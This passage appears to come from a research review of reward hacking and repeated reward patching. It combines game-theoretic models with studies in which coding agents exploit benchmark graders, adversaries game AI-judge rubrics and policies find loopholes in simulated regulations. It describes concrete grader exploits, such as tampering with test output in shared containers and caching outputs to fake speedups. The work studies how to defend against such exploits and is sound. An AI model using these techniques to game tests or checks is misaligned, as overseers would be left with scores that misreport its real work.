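The relative speed of the two sides also matters. In *Human adaptation to adaptive machines converges to game-theoretic equilibria*, Chasnov, Ratliff and Burden (2023) had 20 people play against a machine that adjusted its actions at seven different speeds. When the machine adapted slowly, play settled at a Nash equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its action alone. When the machine adapted fast, play moved to the Stackelberg equilibrium with the human as leader. In reward design, the policy usually adapts faster than the designer because it trains for many steps between patches. This puts the designer in the leader's position, but the designer benefits only by taking the policy's response into account.

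The designer can do this without a theory of how the policy responds. In another of their experiments, the machine played two slightly different rules, compared the costs, and shifted toward the better one. After several rounds, it had steered people to the outcome that was best for the machine.

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares automated reward design systems, in which a language model writes reward programs, trains a policy on each, and revises the most successful. In one round, eight candidate rewards for a button-pressing robot produced success rates from 0% to 89%. Further rounds helped less and less, probably because the revisions mostly adjusted the weights on existing terms.

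These systems are only as good as the score that ranks the candidates. In walking and crawling tasks with a simulated humanoid, 9 of 67 trained policies earned more than 75% of the benchmark's own reward, and the two human raters judged all nine unnatural. Scripted policies that hopped backward or rocked in place scored about as well. A designer can therefore measure how the policy responds to every new reward and still choose a reward that leads it to exploit the benchmark.

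### When each side keeps every strategy it has found

Designers who only react can still reach a stable outcome if both sides keep all their earlier strategies available. *Planning in the Presence of Cost Functions Controlled by an Adversary* (McMahan, Gordon and Blum, 2003) studies a robot that has to cross a building while an opponent places cameras to watch it. Neither side sees the other's choice, and whatever one gains the other loses. The paper's *double oracle* method starts with one path and one camera placement, then repeats three steps.

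1. Find the best random mixture for each side, using only the strategies on its list.
2. Search all of each side's strategies for the best reply to the other side's mixture.
3. Add any new replies to the lists, and stop if there are none.

The method must end, because the lists only grow and each side has a finite number of strategies. When it ends, neither side has a better reply, even among strategies that were never added to the lists, so the two mixtures are an equilibrium of the whole game. In tests with up to 328 possible camera placements, the method took between 14 and 47 rounds.

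If we replace paths with exploits and cameras with checks, this is a proof that patching can end. But *Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games* (2024) proves that the number of rounds needed to finish can grow exponentially in some games.

The proof also requires each search to find the best reply. The attacker and patcher loops that engineers run on real graders cannot guarantee this. Even a complete search guarantees only the best result that the available checks allow. If none of the checks catches a particular profitable exploit, the method ends with the policy using it.

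### One check for two exploits

Suppose a policy has two exploits, A and B. The designer has a check for each but can run only one per attempt. The policy gains 1 from an undetected exploit, loses 3 if caught, and gets 0 for honest work. A designer who reacts to the last exploit runs check A, and the policy moves to exploit B. The designer switches to check B, the policy returns to exploit A, and the cycle never ends. *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) describes the same problem between an inspector and a person who may break a rule, where at least one of them would rather switch whichever actions they choose.

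A random choice ends the cycle. If the designer picks either check with equal probability on each attempt, an exploit escapes half the time, and its expected gain is

½ × 1 + ½ × (−3) = −1.

Honest work now earns more reward than either exploit, although the designer still runs only one check per attempt. This also holds for an uneven split, as long as each check covers more than a quarter of the attempts.

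The double oracle method reaches this solution because it keeps the old check when it adds the new one. In the table, the designer loses whatever the policy gains.

| Round | Checks listed | Strategies listed | Best play with these lists | New reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | Honest work | Check A against honest work | Exploit B |
| 2 | A | Honest work, exploit B | Check A against exploit B | Check B |
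| 3 | A, B | Honest work, exploit B | Check B against honest work | Exploit A |
| 4 | A, B | Honest work, exploits A and B | Random checks against honest work | None |

One random check can deter only a limited number of exploits. If the designer divides it evenly among n exploits, each has an expected gain of 1 − 4/n, which is zero for four exploits and positive for five. Heavier penalties would let one check deter more exploits, but a training system might only set the reward of a caught exploit to zero. In the earlier example with four exploits, three earned more than honest work. To deter those three with zero rewards, the designer has to catch more than 38.8% of attempts at the first, 36.8% at the second and 33.3% at the third. These add up to about 109%, so one check per attempt is slightly too few, but a second check on a tenth of attempts would be enough.

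Randomizing also requires the designer to keep checking when there seems to be nothing left to catch. Suppose each check lowers the designer's payoff by 1 and catching an exploit raises it by 10. A designer who decides afresh each time will check only if at least 10% of attempts are exploits. If the policy gains 1 from an uncaught exploit and loses 3 from a caught one, it avoids exploits only if the designer checks at least 25% of attempts. In equilibrium, a designer who can't commit to a checking rate checks 25% of attempts, and 10% of attempts are still exploits.

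Raising the loss to 9 lowers the equilibrium rate of checking from 25% to 10% but doesn't reduce that tenth. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) finds this "paradox of penalties" in a game between an AI that solves tasks and an auditor. It also cites laboratory experiments in which people inspected less when punishments were higher, although offenders responded to the punishments more than the theory predicts.

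Commitment avoids the paradox. *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) considers an inspector who can make only a limited number of visits over a longer period. If the inspector can commit to a random schedule, the other side obeys the rules as long as any visits remain. Designers of training systems can easily make such a commitment by writing the random choice into the training code and leaving it there.

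However, the policy must not be able to tell which check is running. McMahan and colleagues likewise assume that the robot cannot detect the cameras, and warn that their plans are no longer optimal if it can. Together, the checks must also cover the right exploits. *Audit Games with Multiple Defender Resources* (2014) allows for auditors who lack the expertise or authority to examine certain targets, and randomizing among such auditors does not protect a target that none of them can examine.

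### Retraining until nothing changes

Many patches adjust a reward gradually instead of switching a check on or off. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) provides a theory for such adjustments, although it was developed for predictions that change what they predict. For example, a bank trains a model to predict which applicants will default. Applicants change their finances to look safer, the bank retrains on the new data, and the applicants adjust again. Each time, the bank picks the model with the lowest loss (prediction error) on the data collected under the previous model. A model is *stable* if retraining on the data collected under it returns the same model.

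Whether retraining reaches a stable model depends on three quantities. The sensitivity ε is the most that the data can shift when the model's parameters move by one unit. The curvature γ measures how sharply the loss rises on either side of its minimum. The smoothness β limits how fast the slope of the loss changes as the data or the parameters change. Retraining converges to a single stable model if

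ε < γ/β.

Each round then multiplies the remaining distance by at most εβ/γ. If this factor is 0.5, seven rounds remove 99% of the distance, and if it is 0.9, the same progress can take 44 rounds. At 1 or above, retraining may never settle. In a simulation by Perdomo and colleagues, about 18,000 loan applicants could adjust three of their ten features. Retraining converged within a few rounds when applicants responded weakly and failed to converge when they responded strongly.

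For example, suppose a policy pads each answer with six unnecessary sentences and removes ε of them for each unit of penalty in the reward. After each round, the designer counts the remaining unnecessary sentences, z, and sets the penalty θ equal to z, which minimizes the loss (θ − z)²/2. For this loss, γ and β are both 1, so convergence requires ε < 1. The table gives the penalty after each round.

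| Round | ε = 0.5 | ε = 0.9 | ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.00 |
| 2 | 3.00 | 0.60 | 0.00 |
| 3 | 4.50 | 5.46 | 6.00 |
| 4 | 3.75 | 1.09 | 0.00 |
| 5 | 4.13 | 5.02 | 6.00 |
| Eventually | 4.00 | 3.16 | Never settles |

In the first column, the penalty settles at 4, and the policy still writes four unnecessary sentences per answer. The designer's rule then calls for no further change to the penalty, so the policy's answers stay the same too. The patches have converged, but two thirds of the exploitation remains. A designer who knew how the policy would respond to each penalty, and wanted at most one unnecessary sentence per answer, would have set the penalty at 10 from the start.

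Perdomo and colleagues distinguish the stable model from the best one, which has the lowest loss after the data have responded to it. They prove that the two models are close if the data respond weakly and the loss is not too sensitive to the data. When people adapt strategically, the best model is the Stackelberg solution.

Otherwise the stable model can be the worst one possible, as *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) shows. In a case of its example with γ = β = 1 and ε = 0.8, the model has one parameter θ between −1 and 1, and its loss after the data respond is −0.3θ². The best models are at the two ends and the worst is at zero. Each round of retraining picks the best model for the current data, which multiplies θ by 0.8. Starting from θ = 1, the loss after the data respond rises from −0.30 to −0.19 to −0.12 and continues toward zero.

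### Gradual responses and sudden switches

The convergence theorem covers only gradual responses. In another example from Perdomo and colleagues, the data jump from one value to another when the model's parameter crosses one half. Retraining then alternates between 1 and 0 forever, and no stable model exists. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that such jumps are common in practice, because decision-makers often act only when a prediction crosses a threshold. A policy that always takes the highest-scoring strategy also jumps, because it switches completely as soon as an exploit gains or loses the top score.

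A KL penalty smooths out the switch. With two strategies, the policy's response formula implies that either strategy's share changes by at most λ/4 per unit change in the gap between their rewards. This limit is 0.25 when λ is 1 and 5 when λ is 20. If γ and β are equal, the condition for convergence is met at λ = 1 but not at λ = 20. Patches that settle under light training could therefore start to cycle when developers train harder on the same reward.

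Experiments with simulated control tasks show a similar instability. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* reports that several existing methods for learning or correcting a reward oscillated or got worse as they collected more feedback, because small changes in the reward could cause large changes in the policy's performance. The paper's own method, which mainly corrects the reward for behavior that the original reward overrated, was much steadier in three of the four tasks.

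### Unseen exploits, old habits and new abilities

In all these models, the designer learns what the policy is doing before making the next adjustment. In training, the designer may see only the score. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), which analyzes training on rewards from automatic checkers, points out that the average reward depends on how many answers the checker accepts, not on how many of those are correct. Suppose the checker first accepts 55% of all answers (50% correct, 5% hacks) and later accepts 75% (45% correct, 30% hacks). The reward has risen by 20 points while the share of correct answers has fallen by 5. A designer who sees the reward level off at 75% might conclude that the patches have worked.

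Comparing the policy's behavior with something other than the reward gives a better but limited guarantee. The repair method in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* repeatedly collects judgments of whether the trained policy or a reference policy behaves better, and it keeps them all. If those judgments are free of error and the trained policy stops changing between rounds, a theorem guarantees that it is at least as good as the reference. The theorem rules out reward hacking only between those two policies. In one task, the agent should water every tomato in a garden, but the reference policy waters only some of them, so the theorem would allow a final policy that leaves the rest dry. The trained policies did better than the reference in all four tasks, though the theorem doesn't guarantee this.

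The models of retraining also assume that the same reward always produces the same behavior. Perdomo and colleagues state this as the condition that a model must produce the same data whenever someone deploys it. A policy that keeps training after a patch doesn't meet this condition, because it starts from the behavior it has already learned.

Under the response formula, the effect can be large. Suppose a policy uses an exploit on 1% of attempts, and the exploit earns 0.38 more reward than honest work. Training at λ = 20 raises the exploit's share to 95%. A patch then lowers its reward to 0.05 below that of honest work. If the designer retrains the original model on the patched reward at the same strength, the exploit ends up at about 0.4% of attempts. If the designer instead continues training the policy that learned the exploit, with that policy as the new reference, the exploit still makes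 up 88%. Further training would reduce this share, but a test soon after the patch could wrongly suggest that a sound patch had failed.

The policy's abilities may also grow between patches. *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) studies retraining when part of the data changes for reasons unrelated to the model. If that part always makes up at least a share α of the data, the condition for convergence is easier to meet, ε < γ/((1 − α)β), because the model influences less of the data. But the stable point now moves from round to round, so the designer has to keep following it. In the padding example with ε = 0.5, a more capable policy might find ways to pad an answer with 12 sentences instead of six. The stable penalty then doubles from 4 to 8, and so does the padding that remains.

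## Experiments that patch a reward and then attack it again

The models of retraining can produce almost any outcome, depending on how many exploits a reward source has and how much reward the next one yields. Three 2026 studies measured this by patching a reward source and then searching it for exploits again. One attacked the grading programs of agent benchmarks, one attacked rubrics written by a language model, and one trained a policy in simulated regulations that banned each loophole as the policy found it.

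### One patch for each of ten benchmarks

*Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes BenchJack, a system that directs a coding agent, Anthropic's Claude Code, to attack a benchmark. The agent reads the benchmark's code, lists its flaws, and writes an exploit that scores as high as possible without solving any task. It may not alter the benchmark beforehand, and the exploit may use only information and actions available to a model taking the test. Developers use benchmarks to compare finished models, but they also use similar programs to supply the reward when training agents.

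BenchJack reported 219 flaws in ten popular benchmarks for software repair, web browsing, desktop work and similar tasks. Its exploits scored nearly perfectly on nine of them. On the tenth, AgentBench, the exploit passed all 300 tasks of one type and none of the other 603. Most flaws affected either a single task or every task in a benchmark. Those that affected every task accounted for most of the inflated scores, so the number of flaws is a poor guide to how much reward a policy could gain from them.

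A second coding agent then patched each benchmark. The old exploit almost always failed in the retest. BenchJack looked for a new exploit in the re-attack, and only four of the ten patches cut BenchJack's success rate by more than half. The table gives results for seven benchmarks on which the first exploit had passed nearly every task.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Re-attack rate after one patch |
|---|---|---|
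| Terminal-Bench | Command-line work | 95% |
| SkillsBench | Coding skills | 90% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Software repair | 80% |
| NetArena | Network management | 69% |
| SWE-bench Pro | Software repair | 23% |
| OSWorld | Desktop work | 8% |
| WebArena | Web browsing | 6% |

A developer who ran only the retest would have counted all seven patches as successes. On the first four benchmarks, the patch mostly displaced the exploit, since the new one still passed most of the tasks without solving them.

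### Whether the agent can reach the grader

Wang and colleagues found that the best predictor of whether a patch held was whether the grader read evidence from somewhere the agent could not control, such as a separate container or a process under a different user account. When the agent shares a container with the grader and has full rights in it, the agent can also change any protective files that a patch adds.

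The failed patches were all surface patches, and each new exploit used the same access to the grader's surroundings as the old one. SkillsBench's patch deleted suspicious files below a certain size, and the next exploit used larger files. SWE-bench Verified's patch rejected submissions containing files from a list of risky types, and the next exploit put similar code in an ordinary file. Terminal-Bench's patch marked where the genuine test output began and ended, but the agent could still tamper with the software that produced the output between those marks.

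The two software repair benchmarks are the most useful to compare, because in both the agent fixes a real program and a test suite checks the fix. The patch to SWE-bench Pro moved the program that interprets the test results outside the agent's container, made the agent's workspace read-only during grading, and cut network access. The new attack failed on all 465 tasks from projects in languages other than Python. It succeeded on 171 of the 266 Python tasks (64%), because the outside program still relied on text that the agent's code could influence.

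Wang and colleagues conclude that shared environments are a design choice that has to be undone and that patching the code cannot fix. They credit the benchmarks' original designs for the patches that held. But in SWE-bench Pro, the patch created much of the separation, so a coding agent can sometimes add a mechanism patch to an existing benchmark. Separation alone is also not enough. On MLE-bench, a set of machine learning competitions, the patch removed the private answers from the agent's container, but the answers were still recoverable because the tasks came from public competitions and kept their original record identifiers. MLE-bench is not among the four benchmarks whose re-attack rate fell by more than half.

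The researchers drew this explanation from ten cases they examined after seeing the results, so it is more a plausible pattern than a tested prediction. A direct test would run the same attacker against one benchmark with and without separation.

Some benchmark builders now start by isolating the grader from the agent. *Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) describes a benchmark of 69 long programming tasks. Its graders rebuild the agent's program from source in a separate container and run it under an account that can neither read the expected outputs nor write the score. The builders attacked early versions themselves and added a check after each successful attack. One submission had made an encryption function seem 194 times faster by storing earlier outputs, while an honest reference solution made it 38 times faster. The grader now changes the inputs for every timed call, which defeats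 any exploit that relies on repeated inputs. The builders tested each new check against the attack that prompted it and against reference solutions, but BenchJack's results show that blocking a known attack reveals little about the next one.

### Three rounds on four benchmarks

Wang and colleagues continued with the four benchmarks on which the first patch had worked best: AgentBench, WebArena, OSWorld and SWE-bench Pro. In each round, BenchJack audited the patched version from scratch and the second agent patched whatever BenchJack found. After three rounds, the share of exploitable tasks was below 10% on all four and zero on WebArena and OSWorld.

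This is the strongest experimental evidence here that patching can converge, but it applies to benchmarks that the researchers selected for responding well. WebArena and OSWorld had already fallen to 6% and 8% after one patch, and AgentBench started at 33%, not near 100%. The study gives no reason to expect that more rounds of the same kind would help the other six benchmarks, which the researchers argue need new designs.

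The zeros are also weaker evidence than they look. BenchJack tries to build one simple exploit that works on as many tasks as possible, so a rate of zero on WebArena's 812 tasks is closer to one failed search for a broad exploit than to 812 independent failures. Since many flaws affect a whole benchmark, one new discovery could raise the rate from zero to nearly 100%. The attacker and the patcher were also both Claude Code, so both could miss a flaw that this agent tends to overlook. This is a practical concern, since stronger models broke some of the graders that Zhong and colleagues had patched.

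The loop stops when BenchJack can no longer build a working exploit or when the remaining flaws would need a redesign. Neither condition requires that an honest agent can still pass, so a patch can meet the first one by making a task impossible. One of the OSWorld patches did this for tasks whose expected answer came from the computer that the agent controls. Because the agent could have influenced both the expected answer and the result compared with it, the patched grader gives every agent zero on those tasks, including honest ones. The exploit rate falls, but training on such a task can no longer reward honest work. The honest solver in Zhong and colleagues' loop guards against this.

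BenchJack's rates describe what an attacker can achieve, not what models usually do. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not show frontier models using these exploits in ordinary test runs, and that some exploits may be hard for a model to devise without reading the grader's code. But a policy in training can make many more attempts than an auditor, and the reward reinforces the ones that work.

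### Rubrics that face an attack before training

A rubric for an open-ended task has no boundary like the one between a program and its grader. If an AI judge awards points for mentioning a drug's side effects, an answer can earn those points without saying anything useful. In *Recursive Reward Improvement via Adversarial Meta-Prompt Evolution*, Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried to repair such rubrics automatically. One language model writes medical tasks and a rubric for each, and another model, the solver, trains on them.

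Before a task is used in training, an adversary model reads its rubric and writes an answer that meets as many criteria as possible while being as useless as possible. The same model also writes an honest answer without seeing the rubric. An AI judge scores both answers, and the task passes if the honest one scores at least 0.20 higher. Otherwise, the method rewrites the task and the rubric and attacks them again, for at most two rounds.

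One task asked how to weigh stroke against bleeding in an 82-year-old patient with an irregular heartbeat. The original rubric gave credit for naming a standard scale of stroke risk. An answer that exploited this named the scale, gave the patient too few points for her age, and recommended a reduced drug dose without the information needed to justify it. The repaired rubric checked the score and the reason for the dose, and the average reward for the solver's answers fell from 0.94 to 0.48. The repair comes close to a mechanism patch because it replaces credit for naming a topic with credit for using it correctly, but it covers only one task.

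The study reports two sets of results that seem to conflict. The first comes from patches made during training. The method looked for answers that scored highest on the rubric but lost a comparison made without the rubric, then added criteria against those answers. When the adversary attacked the patched rubrics, it found a new exploit in 247 of 293 cases (84%). The method patched these too, but it was limited to two rounds, so the figures don't show whether further patches would have held.

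The second set covers 2,796 tasks that the method rewrote before training. Over the rewrites of a task, the exploit's mean lead over the honest answer fell from 0.43 to 0.01. After the rewrites, the honest answer scored higher on 33% of the tasks, up from 0.1%, and led by at least the required margin of 0.20 on 22%.

The 84% and the fall in the lead come from different tasks and different kinds of patches. But both patterns also appear within the second set, where the adversary still prevented 78% of the rewritten tasks from passing even though its average lead had almost disappeared. A developer who recorded only whether each attack succeeded would have missed most of the improvement.

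Although the honest answer led by 0.01 on average, the exploit still scored at least as well on about two thirds of the tasks. If the solver learned to produce the exploit, training on those tasks would favor it or, at best, favor neither answer. Dai and colleagues still put every task into the training pool because they wanted to keep the tasks diverse and considered each rewritten version better than the original.

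### How much of the fall comes from keeping the best rewrites

The fall to 0.01 is partly due to the rule for choosing rewrites. The method adopts a rewrite only if a fresh attack shows a smaller lead than before, so the measured lead can never rise. But measured leads also vary by chance, because each attack produces a different exploit. A typical rubric has only three positive criteria, so one changed verdict can move a score by about a third. The rule therefore adopts some rewrites that measured well by luck, along with those that are real improvements.

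A rough calculation suggests that chance could explain less than half of the reported fall of 0.42. Before the rewrites, the honest answer was ahead on only 0.1% of the tasks. If the leads were normally distributed around 0.43, so few values below zero would imply a standard deviation of about 0.14. If all this variation was chance, rewriting did nothing, and the method kept the better of two rewrites whenever it beat the original, the adopted rewrites would still show an average fall of about 0.18. Chance could account for more if the leads had a different distribution. Attacking the final rubrics once more, without using the result to select anything, would give an unbiased figure.

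The rewrites changed the tasks as well as the rubrics, so a lead can shrink because the new task is easier to answer honestly, even if its rubric has a similar flaw. The method limits this by favoring rewrites on which the honest answer scores between 0.15 and 0.92, but that range is wide. Swapping a bad task for a better one works as well as a repair for a developer who can discard tasks freely, but a developer who has to train on a particular task learns less from the result.

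HealthBench Professional, a set of 525 tasks with rubrics written by physicians, provides better evidence because the method did not use it to choose repairs. A solver with 9 billion parameters scored 0.424 on it after training on generated tasks with no repairs. The score rose to 0.506 when the system also revised its instructions for writing tasks and rubrics in response to the solver's errors, and to 0.533 when it added the adversary. Most of the gain came from generating better tasks and rubrics, while the adversary's attacks and the repairs that followed added a modest but useful 2.7 of the 10.9 points.

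Dai and colleagues also had an AI auditor classify 12,147 suspected exploits from training runs on medical, legal, financial and scientific tasks. In a third of them, the answer contained a serious error that no criterion penalized. Another 29% depended on loose wording in a criterion. In 17%, the reward was correct, either because the suspected exploit was at least as good as the answer it was compared with or because both had failed in the same way. If the repaired cases had the same mix, about one repair in six would have targeted an answer that was scored correctly.

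That share may grow as patching continues. In the legal and financial run, false alarms rose from 19% of the suspected exploits in the first half of training to 30% in the second. According to the paper, once training removes the easier flaws, more of the remaining cases involve things the system cannot check, such as whether its own answer key is right. On the scientific and business reports, faulty answer keys rose from 28% to 35%. The reliable information needed for further patches can therefore run out while exploits remain, as Beren feared for AI judges.

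Patches seem to have added few exploits. The auditor attributed only 44 of 12,191 cases to criteria left over from an earlier repair of the same rubric, but may have classified some harmful repairs as faulty answer keys instead. In the finite-flaw model, such a low count would mean that each patch has a small chance of adding a flaw.

### Rules that ban each loophole

In both of those studies, the attacker was a separate model that did not learn from its successes. In SocioHack, a set of 72 simulated regulations that Liu and colleagues built, the attacker is the model being trained. It reads a regulation, the scoring rules and every prohibition so far, then writes a plan in ordinary language. Another language model identifies the actions in the plan, simulates their effects and calculates a score. Each successful loophole becomes a new prohibition, and any plan that violates a prohibition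 scores zero.

Thirty-two of the environments reproduce real regulations as they stood before lawmakers or companies closed known loopholes, so the policy's discoveries can be compared with the historical amendments. In ten rounds of six attempts, the policy found loopholes that matched 61% of the amendments. The same starting model, given the same growing list of prohibitions but no training, matched 43%. Training therefore led the model to more new loopholes than the prohibitions alone did, by moving it away from the plans it would normally write.

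Training had no consistent advantage in the other 40 environments, which the researchers built around planted loopholes. The trained policy matched 52% of the intended patches in both groups of 20. The untrained model, sampled the same number of times without feedback, matched 44% in one group and 61% in the other. Discoveries also levelled off much sooner in these environments. Liu and colleagues attribute this to planted environments having few places to exploit, whereas real regulations have several that interact. The same training method can therefore seem to have found nearly all the loopholes in one environment and keep finding more in another.

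The loopholes the policy found in the drug patent environment also resemble the history of US drug law. The first prohibition blocked repeated 30-month delays to generic competitors, which Congress restricted in 2003. Later prohibitions limited payments that keep generics off the market, which the Supreme Court opened to antitrust challenges in 2013. Others resembled bills that Congress had not passed by 2026. This shows that legislators also face one loophole after another, but it is a single favorable example, and the policy may have learned some of the history from its training text.

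The five longer runs, of 100 rounds each, give the best view of how such a series develops.

| Simulated rules | Distinct loopholes | Round with the best score | Plans that passed in the last round |
|---|---|---|---|
| US government purchasing | 46 | 50 | 0% |
| Airline tickets | 65 | 0 | 17% |
| NBA salary cap | 12 | 36 | 0% |
| Drug patents | 64 | 12 | 0% |
| Credit cards | 32 | 1 | 0% |

The best score came within the first 13 rounds in three environments, but after 36 and 50 rounds in the other two. Scores declined after the peak in four of the five. The loophole counts overstate how many separate flaws the policy found, because many of the later plans only reworded an old scheme. Fewer prohibitions might have been enough if they had blocked the schemes themselves.

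The zeros in the last column are weak evidence that the policy had run out of loopholes. With six plans per round, as in the shorter runs, a policy whose plans pass 10% of the time would still produce no passing plan in about 53% of rounds. The policy may also have learned a style of plan that the newest prohibitions happened to cover.

### Whether the reward guarantees new loopholes

SocioHack bases its reward on a plan's rank and on whether the plan sets a new record, rather than using the simulated score directly. A plan that breaks a prohibition gets 0. A plan that passes but doesn't beat the best score so far gets 0.5 + q, where q is its rank among the passing plans in that round, on a scale from 0 to 1. A plan that sets a new record gets 1 + q. A plan that uses no loophole and has a steady score can set a record only once, while a plan that uses a new loophole can get the higher reward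 whenever it outscores all earlier plans.

The bonus encourages the policy to search for better loopholes, but it cannot explain most of those that accumulated. In the credit card environment, no plan in the 98 rounds after round 1 beat the record set in that round, so none of them could have earned the bonus. The policy must have kept finding loopholes there for other reasons.

The ban on successful loopholes matters more. Once a loophole is banned, repeating it earns nothing, so every later loophole that earns a reward must differ from the earlier ones, at least in how the simulator interprets it. The number of distinct loopholes therefore has to grow as long as the policy keeps finding any that work.

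The ranking also keeps the incentive strong when scores fall. Suppose the best passing plan scores 10,000 in one round and 10 in another. If neither sets a record, both get the same reward, because only their rank within the round matters. In ordinary training on raw scores, the second plan would have a much smaller advantage. The ranking therefore keeps the reward from fully reflecting a decline in scores that might otherwise have weakened the policy's tendency to exploit loopholes.

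Scores peaked early, which suggests that the most valuable loopholes ran out well before the less valuable ones. Later plans kept an old scheme under new wording, which suggests that many prohibitions were superficial. Nothing in the reward requires either result. But the growing count is due in large part to how the experiment works, even though it seems to be the clearest sign that patching never ends.

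The study measures how many historical loopholes the policy found, how new they were, and how specific, feasible and harmful the plans looked. It doesn't measure how an honest plan would score, so its results don't show how much more the loopholes score than honest behavior. A loophole that scores 150 creates a harmful training incentive only if an honest credit card user would score less than 150. The researchers could add a fixed honest plan to every group of attempts and see when it starts to outrank the loopholes.

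An AI model also fills nearly every other role in the simulation. Human annotators agreed with its judgments of which loopholes matched which amendments on 93 of 100 sampled pairs. Three of the seven errors were plans that did what the amendment required, so a few of the policy's "loopholes" actually complied with the amendments. Liu and colleagues present their results as evidence for a mechanism, not as a measure of what would happen to real regulations.

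### Larger penalties and narrower searches

Liu and colleagues multiplied the penalties for bad outcomes in the scoring rules by factors from 0 to 20, while leaving the rewards for good outcomes unchanged. Larger penalties delayed the first successful loophole but barely changed the share of historical loopholes that the policy eventually found, which was still a majority at 20 times the normal penalty.

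This follows from what the penalties covered. In the social media environment, for example, an account loses points if the platform removes its content or suspends it. Multiplying those losses discourages plans that risk removal or suspension but doesn't affect plans that avoid both. Larger penalties therefore favor loopholes that avoid the named outcomes. Similarly, in the arithmetic puzzle described earlier, the size of a penalty hardly mattered once the policy used exploits that the detector missed.

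They also tried four ways of restricting training in the insider trading, corporate tax and bankruptcy environments. Without any restriction, the policy found 70% of the historical loopholes. Making its attempts less random reduced this to 57% at best. With a penalty for moving away from the starting model, it found 67–73%, and larger penalties did not steadily lower the share. Adjusting the target for how varied its outputs should be gave 63–73%, and resetting the trained weights every three rounds gave 67%.

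The differences are small in absolute terms. The figures for each environment move in steps of ten percentage points, which suggests about ten amendments in each. If so, the best defense kept the policy from finding about four of the 21 loopholes it found without the defense, and chance could explain some of that. A less random policy also explores fewer new strategies, including honest ones. These restrictions limit how far the policy searches, but the same strategies still earn a reward.

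### How the three series ended

The studies differ in so many ways at once that their success rates cannot be compared directly.

| | Wang and colleagues | Dai and colleagues | Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward source | Mostly test programs | AI judge with a rubric | AI simulator with written rules |
| Patch | New grader code and tighter access | New criteria, or a rewritten task and rubric | A prohibition against each loophole |
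| Attacker | Coding agent that reads the grader's code | Fixed model that reads the rubric | The policy, which learns from each round |
| When patching stops | No exploit found, or a redesign needed | After two rounds at most | After 10 or 100 rounds |
| Ending it most resembles | Exhaustion on two benchmarks, displacement where agent and grader share an environment | Displacement on most tasks, with a smaller lead | Displacement to loopholes that often score less |

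WebArena and OSWorld come closest to running out of exploits, but only with Claude Code as the attacker, and the OSWorld patches also penalized some honest work. With the rewritten rubrics, honest work scored higher than the adversary's new exploit on about a third of the tasks, though other exploits might still beat it. On the rest, the new exploit scored at least as well as honest work, but usually with a smaller lead than the old one. SocioHack could belong in either group, because its loopholes kept changing and often lost value, but nobody knows when they fell below honest work.

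The evidence favors mechanism patches over surface patches, although none of the studies compared the two while holding everything else fixed. BenchJack comes closest. It used the same attacker on two software repair benchmarks, and the attacker did much worse on the one whose patch moved part of the grader out of its reach. In SocioHack, by contrast, every patch was a sentence that the policy could read, and the policy learned to write text that evaded the patches.

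The size of the search matters as much as the type of attacker. SocioHack's shorter runs gave the policy 60 attempts in each environment, so they had about a 94% chance of missing an exploit that the policy tries once in 1,000 attempts. A training batch the size of Xiaomi's would probably include the same exploit many times if the exploit worked on every task.

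## What decides whether a policy finds the next exploit

Training reinforces only what the policy tries, so an exploit it never tries can stay open for a whole run and do no harm. If no new exploit appears for a while after a patch, either none is left that would raise the reward or the policy hasn't found one yet.

### From one attempt to a habit

For an exploit to spread, the policy has to produce it at least once, the reward source has to accept it, and it has to score better than other attempts at the same task. The last condition depends on how well the policy's legitimate attempts score. Suppose the policy makes 16 attempts at a pass-or-fail task, and one of them is an exploit that passes. A common training algorithm subtracts the group's average score from each attempt's score and divides by the group's standard deviation. This gives the attempt's advantage, which sets how strongly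 training reinforces it.

| Honest attempts that pass, out of 15 | Advantage of the exploit | Exploit's share of the reinforcement |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.9 | 100% |
| 1 | 2.6 | 50% |
| 7 | 1.0 | 13% |
| 15 | 0 | None |

An exploit gets almost four times as much reinforcement on a task where the policy's honest attempts always fail as on one where they succeed about half the time. If every honest attempt succeeds, the exploit gets no reinforcement. This would explain why Lyu and colleagues saw exploits take hold only on hard math problems.

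More attempts per problem also make the policy more likely to find an exploit. If the policy uses an exploit on 1% of attempts, a group of 16 attempts has a 15% chance of including it, and a group of 64 has a 47% chance. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) ran 325 training runs on coding problems with known loopholes and found that more attempts per problem made hacking take over sooner.

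### Hidden rewards for a single word

*Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), from Prime Intellect, a company that offers hosted training for language models, tested how rare an exploit can be and still take over a model's behavior. A Llama model with 1 billion parameters wrote stories about an ancient forest, and the reward included a bonus, hidden from the model, for one particular word. Each run had 100 training steps with 128 attempts per step.

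| Rewarded word | Stories with the word before training | Steps until half the stories had it |
|---|---|---|
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | More than 100 (47.7% at step 100) |

Prime Intellect concludes that rare exploits emerge slowly but are not safe, and that no level of rarity protects against them. The experiment supports the first claim better than the second. At the measured rate, "Tuesday" would appear in about one batch in five even without learning, so training had about 20 chances to reinforce it. An exploit that the policy tries once in a million attempts would have had only about a 1.3% chance of appearing during training. The starting rates are also rough. All are multiples of 1/640, which suggests that "Tuesday" appeared in one of 640 sample stories. If so, its true rate could be anywhere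 from about 0.004% to 0.9%.

In a second set of experiments, the model wrote short texts under checkable rules, such as using no commas and writing exactly five sentences. The hidden bonus rewarded the word "silver", and the difficulty of the visible task varied. When a text had to satisfy every rule to earn the visible reward, the model almost never succeeded, and half its texts contained "silver" by step 38. When only the easiest rule applied, the model satisfied it from the start, and half its texts contained "silver" by step 47. With seven rules and partial credit, the model could keep improving at the visible task, and it took 77 steps for half its texts to contain "silver".

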